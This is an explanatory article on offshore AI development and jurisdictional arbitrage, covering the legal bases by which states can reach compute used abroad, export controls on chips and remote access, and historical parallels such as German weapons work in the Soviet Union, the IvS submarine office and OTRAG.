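# Offshore AI development and the reach of national and treaty limits

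## How a state's law can reach work done in another country

Offshore AI development means doing AI work in another country or on equipment located there. Developers have ordinary reasons for this, such as cheap power and spare chips. When the reason is a stricter law at home, the practice is called jurisdictional arbitrage, which means arranging where work happens, or who formally does it, so that the stricter law does not apply. Many laws claim to cover conduct abroad, so the stricter law may still apply, but the arrangement fails in practice only if the state can enforce that law.

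Suppose a state forbids its companies to carry out training runs above a certain size. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model from data, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses. A company in that state signs a contract with a data centre abroad that holds thousands of AI chips, which are processors built to do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Under this arrangement, called cloud rental, the company pays for time on machines that someone else owns and maintains, and sends them instructions over a network. Its engineers stay in the home office, where they upload the data, start the run, watch it for some weeks and download the model's weights, a file of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Only data and money have crossed the border, but the company now has at home the model that the law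 was meant to prevent.

Something similar has happened under a different kind of law, export controls. *Beyond the Matrix*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, relays a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation into Chinese engineers who carried hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centres. They trained models there on chips that US export rules restricted.

### The parts that can move separately

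A developer can rent chips in one country while its engineers work in another, and it can sign the rental contract through a subsidiary set up for the purpose in a third. It can send training data over a network or carry it on physical drives, and it can bring the weights home or leave them on the foreign server. Customers can use the model from anywhere with an internet connection. A law that covers only one of these parts leaves the developer free to move another. For instance, a ban on shipping chips to a country does not by itself stop that country's companies from using the same chips elsewhere.

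A developer can move a training run abroad without new buildings, machine tools, permits or suppliers if somebody has already built the data centre there. Moving a factory requires all of these and usually takes years, and its products must then pass through customs on the way back. Fifteen trillion tokens of text (the word fragments that language models process), at about four bytes each, come to 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line carries in about 13 hours. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights file, takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a portable drive. A setting can even determine where a finished model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, lists a parameter in Anthropic's interface that confines processing to the United States or leaves it global.

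A state can also reach offshore work through the company that operates the data centre, whose nationality may differ from that of the developer renting it. The largest training runs need thousands of chips in one place, with electricity and cooling to match, and a site of that kind is hard to move. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment value, which the study uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, accounting for 5% of the value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share of value was 56%.

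These figures are rough because data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, Chinese projects are hard to document, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. Still, a developer who leaves US territory to escape US law has a fair chance of renting from an American company.

### The bases of jurisdiction

International law limits what a state may regulate abroad. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024) reports that the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, the standard American summary, requires "a genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates. The International Law Commission (2006), the UN body that works to codify international law, similarly said that a claim to jurisdiction abroad must rest on at least one recognised basis.

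Territory is the oldest and least disputed basis for jurisdiction. Malaysia may regulate a data centre in Malaysia no matter who rents it. A state may also regulate conduct that begins on its territory and ends elsewhere. In the example above, engineers start and supervise the foreign run from their own country, so their government could treat part of the conduct as domestic.

Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) notes that states increasingly use this principle to prosecute their nationals for sexual abuse of children abroad. The principle is also an obvious basis for limiting a state's own AI developers, though a company could weaken such a limit by doing the work through a foreign subsidiary.

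The effects principle lets a state apply its law to foreign conduct that has substantial effects inside the state. Its best-known source is a 1945 US judgment against the Aluminum Company of America, which applied American antitrust law to overseas activities that were intended to affect the United States and did so. European authorities have since used similar reasoning against American technology companies. A state could argue that a dangerous model trained abroad has such effects, but the case would be weaker for a possible future harm than for a price increase that has already happened.

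Under the protective principle, a state may also apply its law to foreign acts that threaten its essential interests, such as counterfeiting its currency or forging its passports. A government that regarded a foreign training run as a threat to national security would probably invoke this principle. Nobody disputes that the principle exists, but Kamminga calls the conditions for using it ill-defined, which makes it an uncertain basis for jurisdiction.

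Under the universality principle, a state needs no connection to a crime to prosecute it if the crime injures the international community as a whole, as genocide, torture and war crimes do. In 1994 Denmark successfully prosecuted a Bosnian Serb under the Geneva Conventions, although the case's only tie to Denmark was the defendant's presence there. The principle does not cover AI training, and only a treaty or a long change in custom could change that.

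Some lists of the bases for jurisdiction add foreign acts that injure a state's nationals, a basis that has long been more controversial. The bases overlap, and governments choose among them to suit their policies. The United States favours the effects principle, which supports its commercial aims, and distrusts universality, which could expose its soldiers to foreign courts. In Kamminga's view, a law that fits one of the bases is not automatically valid, because some bases justify much less than others.

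### Making a rule and enforcing it

On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish coal ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas and cut it in two, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France protested that Turkey had no jurisdiction over a Frenchman's conduct aboard a French ship.

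The two governments took the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule permitting the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In September 1927 the Court found for Turkey, on the casting vote of its president.

The Court distinguished two powers. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, and the Court said that without a permissive rule, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for conduct. The Court left states "a wide measure of discretion" to extend their laws and the authority of their courts to persons, property and acts abroad, unless a specific rule prohibited it. The Court also had a narrower ground for allowing the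 prosecution, because the collision took effect on the Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory, and it knew of no rule against prosecuting on that basis.

The wide discretion had opponents from the start. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* held that, because states are independent, no state's criminal law could bind anyone outside its territory. Later critics have mostly objected to the inference that an act is lawful because nothing forbids it. *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010) called this inference part of "an old, tired view of international law" after the International Court of Justice used it in its opinion on Kosovo's independence. Kamminga finds that state practice does not support the inference either, because states look for a sufficient connection rather than assume that whatever is not forbidden is permitted.

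Criddle goes further than any of these, arguing that a people has a right to choose the laws that govern it, so a foreign state acts unlawfully if it imposes its own rules on them without their consent, even if it can cite effects or security. One of Criddle's examples is the EU's constraints on how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI. The objection does not apply to laws on a state's own nationals abroad, provided they keep their political rights, or to laws that apply norms the other people has already accepted, for instance by treaty. Criddle presents this view as a challenge to conventional wisdom, and few international lawyers would yet accept it. If they did, a limit on AI in a widely ratified treaty would have a much stronger legal basis than the same limit in one country's statute.

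The long dispute over when a state may prescribe law for conduct abroad probably matters less for relocated AI work than its length would imply. A government that wants to regulate such work can nearly always point to some connection, such as its citizens, its companies, its chips or its market. The limit on enforcement is the harder constraint, because a state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent. Kamminga, who criticizes the other half of the judgment, regards this part of the Court's ruling as uncontroversial and still the law. After Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation for the abduction, although an Israeli court still tried him. By contrast, a Scottish court sat in the Netherlands to try two Libyans for the Lockerbie bombing because the British and Dutch governments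 had agreed to it. By the same rule, officials cannot enter a foreign data centre to stop a training run unless the host state lets them.

States can wait for a person to enter their territory, or act at home. Turkey arrested an officer after he came ashore in Constantinople, rather than sending police to France. The US Marine Mammal Protection Act works similarly. It bars imports of fish caught with methods that kill or injure more ocean mammals than US standards allow, so the US can enforce its rules on distant fishing at its own ports. A state can also fine a company that has assets within its borders, or refuse it a licence.

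Other governments can resist when a state applies its law to foreign companies. In 1982 the United States forbade non-US firms to export oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it set penalties for foreign firms that dealt in property that Cuba had expropriated. Affected states protested and passed blocking statutes, which prohibit companies from complying with the foreign rule. The United States eventually suspended enforcement in both disputes.

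### Links between a state and relocated AI work

A jurisdictional link is a fact that lets a state apply its law to particular conduct. Seven main links could apply to AI work abroad, and each lets the state put pressure on a different party.

| Link | The fact that ties the work to the state | Whom the state can compel at home |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the work | The data centre, or the engineers controlling it, are on its territory | The site's operator; the engineers |
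| Nationality of persons | Its citizens take part | Those who live there, return or keep property there |
| Ownership or headquarters | The firm, or the ultimate parent at the top of its ownership chain, belongs to the state or to a restricted group | The parent or affiliate inside the state |
| Origin and location of chips | The chips came from the state, contain its technology or pass through it | Chip designers, exporters and resellers |
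| Supply of a service | A company under its law rents out the computing time | The cloud provider |
| Sale into a market | Customers in the state use the model or its output | The seller, through fines or exclusion |
| Source of money | Investors, lenders or a stock exchange in the state finance the firm | The investors, banks and exchange |

One computation can have several of these links, each to a different state. Hawkins and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Training*, distinguish the territory where computing happens, the provider's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality. If a Chinese provider runs American chips in Malaysia, the computation is linked to all three countries.

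The links also last for different lengths of time. A government has the most power over a chip before it is exported. After the sale, it has to check who uses the chip and for what, detect resale through third countries and notice when a restricted party gets the same computing power from a cloud service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that export controls depend on all these abilities but don't provide them. The service link still works after chips are installed, because a provider can keep records of what a customer runs and can cut the customer off. Richardson and colleagues argue for using providers in this way, but caution that a legal claim over a data centre doesn't guarantee control of it. Control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and what other governments have agreed to.

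### Limits on AI in December 2026

Export controls are the most developed kind of limit. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how the controls then spread from chips to models. A framework of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. The government later rescinded it but kept the underlying legal powers, and a subsequent letter required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person anywhere. For years, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses that gap with a test based on where the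 customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Market rules set conditions for selling or using AI in a territory. The main example, the EU AI Act, also covers providers outside the Union when people use their systems' output inside it. Many possible host countries have nothing comparable. For example, CSIS notes that the AI governance guide the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted in 2024 is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. Treaties that would cap or halt large training runs are still proposals.

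Most of the evidence about AI developers who move their work therefore concerns US controls on chips, and very little concerns limits adopted for safety. A safety limit on a government's own developers would be easier to enforce in one respect, because their managers, offices and bank accounts would be within its reach. Chip controls target companies in a rival state that does not want to help enforce them. But chips come from a few makers and can be counted, while officials enforcing a safety limit would have to detect a computation, which is harder. Arms control offers older evidence on this point, including cases in which the government that had accepted the limit moved the work itself.

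## German weapons testing in the Soviet Union, 1922 to 1933

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany and the Allies signed in 1919 after the First World War, cut the German army to 100,000 men and barred it from having aircraft, tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and poison gas. The army, or Reichswehr, moved much of the forbidden work to the Soviet Union, where it trained pilots and tank crews, tested prototypes and experimented with gas. The Soviet Union was a non-party state, meaning it had not joined the treaty and had no obligations under it. The Allies had not invited Russia, then in a civil war, to the 1919 peace conference.

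### The wording of the disarmament clauses

Part V of the treaty limits German arms in different ways, and the limits in Article 171 depend on place. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V of the Versailles Treaty* (1919) reproduces the article, which states that the manufacture and importation of poison gases "are strictly forbidden in Germany" and also prohibits "the manufacture and the importation into Germany" of tanks and armoured cars. Neither ban mentions tests or training in another country.

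Article 198 has no such geographical limit: "The armed forces of Germany must not include any military or naval air forces." A German army squadron breaches this rule wherever it is based.

In Article 179 of the Treaty of Versailles, Germany agreed not to send a military, naval or air mission to any foreign country. It also agreed to take "appropriate measures" to stop its nationals from leaving to join a foreign force or give military instruction abroad. This second obligation applied to people because of their nationality, as a similar one does in the later Chemical Weapons Convention, and it left Germany to police its own citizens.

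Article 168 also allowed war material to be made only in factories whose location the Allies had approved, and closed all other establishments for making, storing or designing it. Article 170 banned importing war material into Germany, making it for foreign countries and exporting it to them. Both clauses plainly covered a factory in Essen, but it was less clear whether they covered a German firm's factory near Moscow.

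### Special Group R, Rapallo and the cover company

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, wanted a place for the banned industries beyond the reach of Allied inspectors. He also saw Moscow as a natural partner, because both countries had lost land to the new Polish state and wanted Poland gone. According to the historian Ian Ona Johnson, in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* (2024), the Reichswehr set up a secret office in 1921 called Sondergruppe Russland (Special Group R). Its staff looked for German firms willing to work in the Soviet Union and helped them negotiate.

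The Soviet government offered these firms concessions, contracts under which a foreign company leased and ran a Soviet mine, farm or factory and shared the profits with the state. Lenin signed the first one with a German firm in July 1921. Over the next twelve years the Red Army's negotiators worked on 255 concession or technical-aid agreements with German companies.

In March 1922 the German army, through Special Group R, signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build aircraft in the Soviet Union. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, dates the contract to 15 March, a month before the two governments signed the Treaty of Rapallo. The treaty restored diplomatic relations, cancelled debts and claims for damages, and gave each side favourable trading terms. It had no secret military annex, according to the editor's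 introduction to a memoir by Speidel (1953), in *Reichswehr und Rote Armee*, though many people later suspected one. The armies reached their understandings separately, but Rapallo made the military arrangements easier because the two countries could now exchange ambassadors and the German government could provide capital.

Helm Speidel, an air officer, worked on the Russian programme at the ministry in Berlin and also flew in Russia. His account is valuable but rests on memory, because the army had systematically destroyed most of the papers while the programme was still running.

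The army handled its early business through a cover company, the Gesellschaft zur Förderung gewerblicher Unternehmungen (Society for the Promotion of Commercial Enterprises), or GEFU, with offices in Berlin and Moscow. GEFU was meant to help build up Soviet arms factories, which Moscow was pressing for, and to obtain artillery shells, which the Reichswehr could neither make at home nor buy from the Allies. In 1925 GEFU became the Wirtschaftskontor (roughly "economic office"), or WIKO.

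The largest project was the Junkers plant at Fili, outside Moscow, in which the Reichswehr invested directly. Michael Mints (2023), in a Russian review of Johnson's book *Faustian Bargain*, gives its total output under German management as 150 aircraft. This small return disappointed the Germans, but it was a large number for the Soviet air force, which had only 173 serviceable aircraft in 1924. The Soviet government bought out Fili in 1927, along with a German-backed chemical weapons plant called Bersol, and Fili later built the country's heavy bombers.

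Besides factories, the Reichswehr needed somewhere to keep its specialists employed and up to date with foreign armies, and the Red Army wanted German capital, machine tools, designs and, above all, training for its officers. By Johnson's count, 156 senior Soviet officers eventually went to Germany for manoeuvres and courses.

The treaty bound the German state and not only its generals, so it matters how much the government knew. Seeckt wrote in September 1922 that the government must not have even "official knowledge" of the dealings. Johnson's earlier article for War on the Rocks, *Sowing the Wind*, describes the government as largely ignorant of the work. But Burns and Urquidi cite research finding that leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s had at least a general idea of the secret operations and that some helped. The second view seems better supported, because Speidel personally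 briefed Defence Minister Wilhelm Groener on the flying in Russia, and the ministry let a few trusted members of parliament see the secret budget that paid for it.

### Lipetsk, Kama and Tomka

From the mid-1920s the two armies concentrated more on joint stations. According to Speidel, the Germans paid for them from a hidden "blue budget". Officials removed this part from the defence ministry's budget and put fictitious items in its place before the ministry submitted the budget to parliament. The inspectorates for aviation, artillery and motor transport each used the hidden money to run one station.

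The air station at Lipetsk, a town southeast of Moscow, came first. The Soviets initially offered an airfield at Odessa, which would have suited both land planes and seaplanes, but the German navy dropped out and the army accepted Lipetsk. Speidel dates the start of building to 1924, and Johnson dates the German lease to 1925. The first aircraft were Dutch Fokker fighters, about 100 by Speidel's recollection. The army bought them with money that Germans had collected in 1923 to support passive resistance to the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr.

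The German army used Lipetsk for the training and testing it could not hide at home. Pilots could learn to fly at civilian schools in Germany, but they could not train there on fighters, and observers could not practise in warplanes. Manufacturers could build new aircraft in Germany and test how they flew, first at their own fields and then at a secret airfield at Rechlin. An aircraft fitted with military equipment could not pass as civilian, so the Reichswehr did that part of the testing at Lipetsk. According to Johnson, six of Germany's seven remaining aircraft makers were under contract to develop prototypes for the station. War on the Rocks reports that all seven were, and that nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived there over the years.

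The running costs were modest. Speidel puts spending on all secret aviation at about 10 million marks a year in the decade before 1933. Exactly 2 million of that went to Lipetsk each year, or some 20 million over the ten years, excluding the expensive initial construction and the first fighters. About 3 million a year went to technical development in both countries, and about 5 million to activities in Germany such as basic flying lessons and refresher courses.

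The tank station, which the Germans called Kama, lay near Kazan on the Volga, about 800 kilometres east of Moscow. Johnson dates its opening to 1927, while Speidel remembered it as about 1930. An unpublished memoir by one of its students covers the years 1929 to 1933, so the armies may have set up the site well before regular teaching began. More than 200 Soviet and German students took summer courses there in driving, commanding and maintaining armoured vehicles. Krupp, Rheinmetall and Daimler sent delegations to work on prototypes. Johnson quotes a Red Army report listing what Soviet designers took from them, including a Krupp suspension, welded hulls and gun sights. The Germans in turn borrowed the three-man turret of a Soviet tank, which freed the commander from loading or aiming the gun.

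Sources disagree about when Tomka, the gas-testing station, began. Speidel remembered it opening in about 1927 or 1928 near Saratov, on the lower Volga, under a made-up place name. Johnson's article in War on the Rocks says gas work started in 1926 at two sites, including Tomka, which it places near Samara. Johnson's later paper resolves most of the conflict. The armies signed a contract in August 1926 and began at Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow, where German chemists posed as employees of a Society for Agricultural Products. That autumn they tried different ways of spraying gas from aircraft. Some runs were so inaccurate that the nearness of Moscow became a problem, and the armies planned a larger, purpose-built site in the Saratov region. Tomka therefore probably dates from 1927 or 1928, and the programme from 1926.

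According to Mints's summary of Johnson's findings, the Germans concluded from the gas trials that gas did not suit fast-moving warfare and that aerial gas attacks on cities would cost too much for what they achieved.

### Clear and arguable breaches

The table applies the treaty's wording to each activity. The assessments follow from the text, since no court ever ruled on them.

| Activity | Clause | Was it a breach? |
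|---|---|---|
| German officers training on warplanes at Lipetsk | 198: no air forces | Clear. Serving officers took part, under an aviation inspectorate hidden in the defence ministry |
| Germans teaching Soviet pilots and tank crews | 179: no missions or military instruction abroad | Clear |
| Bringing shells from Russia to Germany | 170: no imports of war material | Clear |
| Building warplanes in Germany for tests at Lipetsk | 168 and 170: approved factories only, no exports | Fairly clear, though a firm could call an unarmed aircraft civilian |
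| Junkers building aircraft at Fili | 168 and 170 | Arguable. The factory was abroad and privately run, but had army money |
| Germans learning to use tanks at Kama | 171: no making or importing tanks in Germany | Arguable. The article does not mention training |
| Gas trials at Podosinki and Tomka | 171: no making or importing gas in Germany | Arguable. The trials took place outside Germany |
| Soviet officers attending courses in Germany | 179 | Probably not, since the article covers instruction "in any foreign country" |

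Germany's legal defence was strongest where the treaty's limits were defined by place. Burns and Urquidi suggest that making forbidden weapons abroad through private firms, even with a military subsidy, was a "legal" way around the treaty (the quotation marks are theirs). But Article 171 begins by treating the use of gas as already prohibited, without mentioning place, although spraying it over an empty test range is not obviously "use" in the sense of war. Article 168 also lacks the words "in Germany". It cannot have covered every arms factory in the world, but the Allies could have read it as covering every factory that Germany's army paid for.

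The wording of Article 179 was much harder to escape. In 1924 Seeckt sent a small team of former air force officers under Martin Fiebig to help reorganise the Red Army's flight schools, which was almost exactly what the article prohibited. But the article relied on Germany to stop its nationals from leaving, and the German army was sending them. The article had little force elsewhere either. The US State Department's *Recruiting and military training*, an annotated text of these clauses, notes that German officers frequently found work in military missions abroad.

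### Why inspection missed the stations

The Treaty of Versailles created Allied military, naval and air commissions of control, and Article 205 entitled their inspectors to go to "any point whatever in German territory". That right did not extend to Lipetsk, and a treaty with Germany could not have extended it there, because only the Soviet government could consent to inspections on Soviet soil.

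Even inside Germany the commissions were weak. The military commission had 337 officers and about 700 other soldiers for the whole country. Burns and Urquidi describe the commissions as inspection and auditing bodies with no real enforcement powers. When inspectors met obstruction, they had to ask higher Allied authorities to put pressure on Berlin. During the Ruhr occupation of 1923 the German government refused to deal with French or Belgian officers, and inspection practically stopped for almost two years.

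The air commission had the most relevant expertise, but it was the first to close. The State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* records that it ended in March 1922, before the Reichswehr had an airfield in Russia. A smaller committee replaced it until August 1926, but needed German permission for most of its inspections. The naval commission closed in 1924 and the military commission on 31 January 1927. Germany had to pay for all of them. The total was about 28.8 million gold marks, more than Speidel's figure for ten years of running Lipetsk.

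Burns and Urquidi judge, based on German documents captured in the Second World War, that the inspectors found every important violation. This can only be true of work inside Germany, because the same study lists the Soviet collaboration among the operations that the commissions failed to uncover. In late 1924, during construction at Lipetsk, inspectors made almost 800 visits across Germany in six weeks. They found that the army had revived its general staff under another name, was training short-term recruits and had kept surplus weapons. The inspectors were fairly good at finding violations inside Germany, which gave the army a reason to do its most incriminating work abroad.

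The foreign work left traces in Germany. It needed a planning staff in Berlin, a false budget, and factories to build the prototypes. Speidel recalled that the growing number of trained flyers in Germany became harder to disguise each year. If inspectors had stayed after 1927 and had access to the ministry's accounts, they might have inferred from within Germany that the stations existed.

### The exposure of December 1926

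Junkers, a business partner in the arrangement, had lost a great deal of money at Fili, and in 1926 the company's owner leaked details of the arrangement to members of the German parliament. On 3 December the *Manchester Guardian* reported that munitions had gone from Russia to Germany under a secret plan between Reichswehr and Soviet officers.

On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, the Social Democrat who had proclaimed the German republic in 1918, told parliament about Special Group R, GEFU, GEFU's successor, the Junkers contract, the financing, and three ships that had carried munitions from Leningrad to Stettin. According to the introduction to Speidel's memoir, much of this was right or half right, but Scheidemann was vague about the weapons work on foreign soil. The chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, issued a denial. Much of the debate then turned into a quarrel between the Social Democrats and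 the Communists, who did not want to hear that Soviet shells might have killed German workers.

The German government fell after losing a vote of no confidence. The army's Russian policy survived, and the work expanded after what Johnson calls a brief "political pause" and further revelations in early 1928. Stalin approved the expansion, as did the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, who had recently won the Nobel Peace Prize.

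The Allies did even less. On 11 December, eight days after the *Guardian* article, they announced that the last commission would leave Germany at the end of January. The inspectors left on schedule despite Scheidemann's speech. In War on the Rocks, Johnson quotes the commission's final report: "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming".

Neither ignorance nor legal doubt explains the Allies' inaction. From December 1926 they knew about the aircraft plant, the cover company and the shells, though they may not have known what went on at each station. Importing shells plainly breached Article 170. The Allies could also have applied pressure, because their troops still occupied part of the Rhineland.

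The main reason seems to be that Britain and France had disagreed about Germany since 1920, a dispute Burns and Urquidi trace through successive conferences. British leaders tended to believe that the German government was doing what it could in difficult conditions, and they favored patience. The French thought it was acting in bad faith and wanted to occupy more territory. France and Belgium had tried that in the Ruhr, but Britain had dissociated itself from the operation. By late 1926 the Allies had signed the Locarno agreements with Germany and admitted it to the League of Nations, and the British were impatient to end military control. Commercial interests also favored ending it, because British and American companies wanted business in both Germany and the Soviet Union. France was the government most inclined to act, but it was not strong enough to act alone.

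Supervision passed to the League, where France had sought a permanent system of control for the Rhineland but had dropped the demand when Germany and Britain opposed it. That system would not have covered Lipetsk even if it had been adopted.

### Closure and the effect on rearmament

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and let most of the stations run for one more training season. *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk* (Korrell, 2007) dates the German withdrawal from the flying school to 12 October 1933. The army had gone to Russia because it could not do this work openly in Germany. Hitler ended the arrangement partly because he hated communism and partly because he now felt confident enough to do the work at home. The Soviets wanted to continue, and between 1934 and 1938 their envoys repeatedly offered to revive the partnership. In March 1935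 Germany openly reintroduced conscription, which Article 173 had abolished.

Johnson makes the strongest case that the stations mattered, arguing in War on the Rocks that Hitler could not have launched wars of conquest without the technical results of the cooperation. In the 2024 paper, the argument rests on British and French perceptions of German strength. Germany already had prototypes, tactics and trained officers at the start of 1933, so it rearmed faster than its rivals could respond. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, the chief of the French general staff believed that the German army was already the strongest in Europe and advised against a military response. Johnson attributes the later policy of appeasement largely to this head start.

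Mints, citing Johnson's book, reports that several hundred German officers trained in the Soviet Union at a time when the Treaty of Versailles allowed the army only 4,000 officers. Many of them later taught the new air force and tank units. Speidel, who had reason to think well of the project, wrote that Germany could not have trained military pilots at all without Lipetsk.

Some evidence suggests that the Soviet stations had a smaller effect. In an otherwise favourable review, Mints points out that the tanks and aircraft with which Germany entered the war date from after 1933 and had not been tested at the stations. Their designers drew on research from Kama and Lipetsk, but this is a weaker connection than Johnson described in his earlier article, where he wrote that engineers at Kazan tested designs that led to the main German tanks. Speidel's budget is also a reason for some caution.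 Lipetsk received a fifth of the money for secret aviation and half went on activities inside Germany, so the station was the last stage of a larger programme at home.

Allied choices account for much of the rest. Johnson's own paper records that France cut its army by a tenth in 1933 and did not begin serious defence measures until 1936, and that Britain was still reducing its military spending when Hitler came to power. Neither decision depended on what happened at Lipetsk or Kama, so the claim that Hitler could not have gone to war without the stations looks too strong. The stations probably saved Germany several years in training pilots and tank officers, and less time in designing aircraft and tanks.

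## Later weapons programmes moved to partner countries

While the German army trained at Lipetsk, the navy kept up its submarine skills through a company in the Netherlands that sold designs to foreign customers. Three later programmes also needed a foreign government's consent: a West German rocket company testing in Africa, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq tried to build together, and an Iranian drone that Russia now makes in large numbers. Outside governments tried to stop all three, with mixed results.

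### IvS, the submarine office in The Hague

The Treaty of Versailles kept submarines out of the German fleet. Article 191, in the Mazal Library's text, also banned making or buying any submarine "in Germany", including commercial ones. Like the ban on tanks, this ban was defined by location.

On 21 July 1922 three German shipbuilders, AG Vulcan, AG Weser and Krupp's Germaniawerft, founded a Dutch company called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (engineering office for shipbuilding), or IvS. The German navy funded it. The staff worked in Kiel until 1925, when eleven people moved to The Hague after the company had settled its legal position with the Dutch government. The parent yards in Germany still did design work.

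IvS designed submarines for foreign navies. A Rotterdam yard built two for Turkey in 1927. A yard in Cádiz built another, the E-1, in 1929 and 1930, but Spain lost interest and Turkey bought it in 1935. Between 1927 and 1933 a Finnish yard at Turku built four more. The contracts let IvS employees, many of them former German naval men, help select and train the crews and join the sea trials. The German navy could therefore learn how its prototypes performed without owning any. The E-1 led to the German Type I submarine, the small Finnish *Vesikko* to the Type II, and three larger Finnish boats to the Type VII, the most numerous German submarine of the Second World War.

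The Nuremberg trials later produced conflicting views on whether this broke the treaty. In May 1946 Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy from 1928, testified that German designers were free to help Finnish engineers plan a submarine (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for IMT*). Prosecutors in the Krupp case read Article 191 more broadly, telling the court in December 1947 that it forbade Germany to construct or acquire "any submarines whatsoever" (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for NMT 10*).

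The treaty's wording supports Raeder's defence on the Finnish boats, because a Finnish yard built them in Finland, but other clauses make the defence much weaker. Article 168's ban on unapproved design work would have covered drawing offices in the German yards. Raeder also admitted that the navy had ordered submarine parts abroad and brought them into Germany in early 1935. Article 170 prohibited imports of war material of every kind, although Raeder's lawyer suggested that the treaty banned only complete submarines.

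The officials involved were also at risk under German law, because the treaty was a law of the Reich. In January 1927 the Defence Ministry's own legal division warned that ministers who helped prepare forces above the treaty limits could face indictment at parliament's request. So the navy had to hide the money from German deputies as well as from the Allies.

Captain Walter Lohmann managed the navy's secret funds. In 1927 a Berlin newspaper revealed that he had put some of them into a film company, and the defence minister lost his job over the scandal. *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937), a classified navy history, describes what followed. Its table of contents, which the French history site PHDN reproduces from the trial record, lists the winding up of projects "which could not be advocated" and the continuation of others. From 1928 the government tacitly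 approved the secret rearmament, "behind the backs of the legislative bodies". The exposure ended some of Lohmann's ventures but also brought the rearmament under closer government direction.

The office in The Hague was hardly a secret. Warshipsresearch (2017), a naval history blog, reproduces an old press article that calls it "notorious" and reports 40 Germans on its staff. The article was about seven young Soviet engineers who had come to spend a year there, and whom the Dutch foreign ministry had welcomed without asking questions. The Soviet navy later developed its own S-class submarines from the E-1, and one of them sank the German transport *Wilhelm Gustloff* in 1945.

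Like the Soviet Union, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Turkey were non-party states, and Allied inspectors had no access to their shipyards. According to Raeder's account in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, when the naval inspectors left Kiel, one of them told the German staff, "You have not said a single true word", and thanked them for doing it so cleverly.

No government ever closed IvS, which kept its Dutch office until 1945. Britain removed the need for it in June 1935 by signing a naval agreement with Germany. According to the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, Britain accepted Germany's right to as many submarines as it had itself, and Germany agreed to stay within 45% of British tonnage. The German navy had been storing submarine parts in sheds, and Raeder testified that the first new submarine was in the water by the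 end of June.

### OTRAG in Zaire and Libya

The 1954 agreements that allowed West Germany to rearm contained the same kind of geographical limit. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons "in its territory", and accepted a similar limit on long-range missiles that the allies could agree to relax. The Western European Union, the defence pact that recorded these promises, had the right to check factories in West Germany but not in Africa.

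Lutz Kayser, an engineer from Stuttgart, founded Orbital Transport- und Raketen-Aktiengesellschaft, or OTRAG, in the mid-1970s. The company planned to launch satellites of one to ten tons at about a tenth of the usual cost, using rockets assembled from identical, mass-produced units. Several hundred private investors funded it, partly because West German tax rules let them write off losses.

OTRAG had an ordinary reason to go abroad, since West Germany had no large empty area to fire rockets over. In 1976 President Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire leased the company about 100,000 square kilometres in the southern province of Shaba. OTRAG built an airfield and made three test flights there in 1977 and 1978.

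There was no cover company and little secrecy. The dispute was over the rockets' purpose, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. The Soviet Union accused the West German government of using a private firm to escape its missile limits. Angola, whose Soviet-backed government was on bad terms with Mobutu, did not want a rocket range next door. France also objected. It had long opposed German work on large rockets and was leading the development of Ariane, a competing satellite launcher.

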